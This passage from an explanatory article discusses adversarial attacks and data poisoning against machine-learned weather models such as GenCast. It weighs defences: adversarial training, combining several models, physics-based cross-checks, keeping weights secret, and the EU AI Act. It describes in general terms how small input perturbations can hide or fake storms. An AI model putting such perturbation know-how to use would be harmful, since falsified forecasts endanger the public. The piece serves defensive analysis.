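The GenCast attack may be such a case. If its largest temperature perturbation, about 0.07 K, grew fourfold per day, it would reach 1.1 K after two days. Concentrating it tenfold in 1% of the grid would raise this to 11 K, still less than half the 24.6 K that GenCast produced. The comparison is rough because errors in small-scale convection can grow faster and the attack also changed winds and other variables, but it suggests that part of GenCast's response is a fault that training could remove without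 reducing forecast skill.

A developer could run a physics-based model from the altered state and use its forecast as the training target $y$. The network would then learn to ignore a change only where that change has little effect on the physics-based model's forecast. Each altered example would need a balanced starting state and its own run of that model.

Even without that step, adversarial training takes a lot of computing. With the GenCast attack, preparing each altered example would take roughly 400 times as much computing as one ordinary training step, though a weaker attack with fewer rounds would take less. Imgrund and colleagues think adversarial training would probably require too much computing, or that the resulting model would forecast less well, and they leave the question to meteorologists.

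Mahendran and colleagues warn that this kind of training smooths a model's response, which tends to reduce its accuracy and its confidence in its forecasts. Some learned models already respond too weakly to tiny random errors, so further smoothing could make their ensembles even more overconfident.

No published study appears to have trained a global weather model adversarially, so nobody has measured how much protection this would give or how much forecast skill the model would lose. Nobody has a certifiably robust weather model either, meaning one with a proof that input changes below a stated size can alter its forecast by no more than a stated amount. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers at least test new models against attacks like theirs. Attacks might still succeed against a more robust model, but they would need larger perturbations, which are easier to detect.

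An attacker could instead tamper with the training data (data poisoning). Mahendran and colleagues consider this impractical because it affects only future models and because most training data comes from well-documented archives such as ERA5, where others could easily spot a change. They think the risk is greater for systems that retrain continuously.

### Comparing forecasts

An ensemble from one model gives little protection because its members share the same weights. The GenCast attack shifted the median of five forecasts, so most members must have moved. Mahendran and colleagues suggest combining several models, since an attacker would then need one perturbation that misleads all or most of them, and there might not be one within the normal noise.

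A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose an attacker knows the weights of $k$ models, each responds in proportion to small changes, and the attacker wants the same false result from all of them. If their gradients have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the smallest perturbation that works is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

times as large as the one needed for a single model.

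| Number of models | Unrelated gradients ($\rho = 0$) | Partly shared gradients ($\rho = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor never exceeds 1.4, however many models the centre adds. A substantial correlation is plausible because most of the models were trained on ERA5. In this calculation, ten public models of similar design protect a forecast less than two uncorrelated models would. A model with secret weights adds more protection because the attacker can't include its gradient in the attack. When ECMWF stopped running outside developers' models in real time, it also lost a ready source of comparisons.

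A centre could run a physics-based model as a check whenever the learned model forecasts something extreme. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate for two reasons. If an attacker has hidden a storm, the learned forecast shows nothing extreme, so the centre doesn't run the check. And if the two forecasts differ, the centre can't tell from that which one is wrong, because learned models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

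Checking every forecast would answer the first objection, because the hidden storm would still appear in the physics-based forecast unless the perturbation hid it there too. This would take little extra work at a centre that already runs both kinds of model every day. The second objection would remain, and there would be more disagreements to investigate. If the models disagree about extreme weather in one city in 200 on an ordinary day, a centre that watches 1,000 cities would have to investigate an average of five disagreements a day, almost none of them caused by manipulation.

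The two models usually also start from the same analysis, so a gross error in it can mislead both. A centre could learn more by running each model from its own analysis and from another centre's. Learned models need little enough computing power to make this practical.

| Where the suspicious forecast appears | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both models, but only from the centre's own analysis | Bad input, or real information that the other centre missed |
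| The learned model, from both analyses | A fault in the learned model, or a bad observation that both centres used |
| The learned model, only from the centre's own analysis | A pattern to which this model is unusually sensitive, accidental or calculated |
| Both models, from both analyses | Real weather, or a shared error |

The GenCast attack would produce the pattern in the third row if its perturbation did not grow in a physics-based model and the attacker had reached only one centre. The table is only a guide to where to look first, because a finely balanced weather situation can produce the same pattern without any fault. Learned models can also perform worse when they start from an unfamiliar analysis, as the old AIFS did when it started from ECMWF's upgraded analysis.

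### Whether to delay learned forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that centres should delay large-scale use of learned models "unless the underlying data sources can be fully trusted". For military and space operations, they recommend using only trusted and carefully validated observations, even if this makes forecasts somewhat less accurate.

Using only trusted sources could exclude many satellites. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 American weather satellites, 14 European and 3 Chinese among those that contribute to global assimilation. Of these 66, a centre that trusted only European satellites would keep 14, and one that trusted only Chinese satellites would keep 3. Imgrund and colleagues also admit that a determined attacker could still compromise a trusted source, so full trust may be unattainable. In that case their condition, read strictly, would postpone learned forecasts indefinitely.

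Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack on an operational system. They see plausible motives for one in insurance, property and commodity trading, but consider an attack that hides a disaster very unlikely. They recommend continuous monitoring, voluntary codes of conduct and red-teaming, in which a team hired by the defender tries to break the system. They also suggest outside audits and openness about attempted attacks.

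No attacks have been observed, but that is weak reassurance, since a successful one would look like an ordinary bad forecast and the first learned models entered daily service only recently. Delaying the use of learned models, however, would certainly do harm if they do give earlier warning of extreme weather, as Imgrund and colleagues themselves believe.

Despite their different conclusions, both groups doubt that monitoring can catch a careful attacker, expect adversarial training to reduce forecast skill, and prioritise securing the data. They differ mainly on whether centres should use learned models in the meantime. Centres already use them, though the Met Office still bases severe weather warnings on physics-based forecasts, which limits the harm a false learned forecast could do there.

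*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* takes a position between the two. Kuglitsch, Dramsch and their colleagues call the risks relatively manageable for now, but worry about someone slightly altering data from many stations at once and about end-to-end models that skip assimilation. They want people to review questionable data and model results, and they want operators, weather services and forecasting centres to report anomalies to one another. They acknowledge that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on time. Dramsch works on the AIFS at ECMWF, and two ECMWF staff members reviewed the white paper by Mahendran and colleagues, but neither document is an official ECMWF position.

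### Publishing the weights

Imgrund and colleagues expect that keeping the weights of future models secret would greatly hinder attackers.

Mahendran and colleagues defend making models public because outside researchers can find errors in them and companies can build services on them, though they accept that public release reduces security somewhat. They add that an attacker with the weights would usually still have to break into a system to alter the input. The GenCast study supports their case, because the researchers needed public weights to find the weakness, and any centre can now use their code to test its own model.

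It is also too late to keep the weights of models such as GraphCast secret, because thousands of people may already have them. A centre could fine-tune a public model and keep the new weights private at little cost, but nobody appears to have tested whether an attack calculated on the public model would still work on the private one.

Publishing explanations of a forecast carries a smaller risk of the same kind. Mahendran and colleagues note that methods that show which inputs matter most can help an attacker choose what to change. An attacker can also alter an input so that the forecast changes while the explanation stays the same, which would mislead a forecaster who relied on the explanation to spot problems.

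### What the EU AI Act requires

According to Mahendran and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because individual states are responsible for issuing warnings. The Act's strictest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system understand its limits and can detect anomalies. Article 15 requires measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include those used in the attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet.

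The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk class, and Mahendran and colleagues propose one for meteorology based on these two articles. The code would not bind a centre that declined to sign it. The white paper also leaves open how a centre would show that it complies. There are no established benchmarks for attacks on a model's inputs, so red-teaming and penetration tests are the main ways to check.
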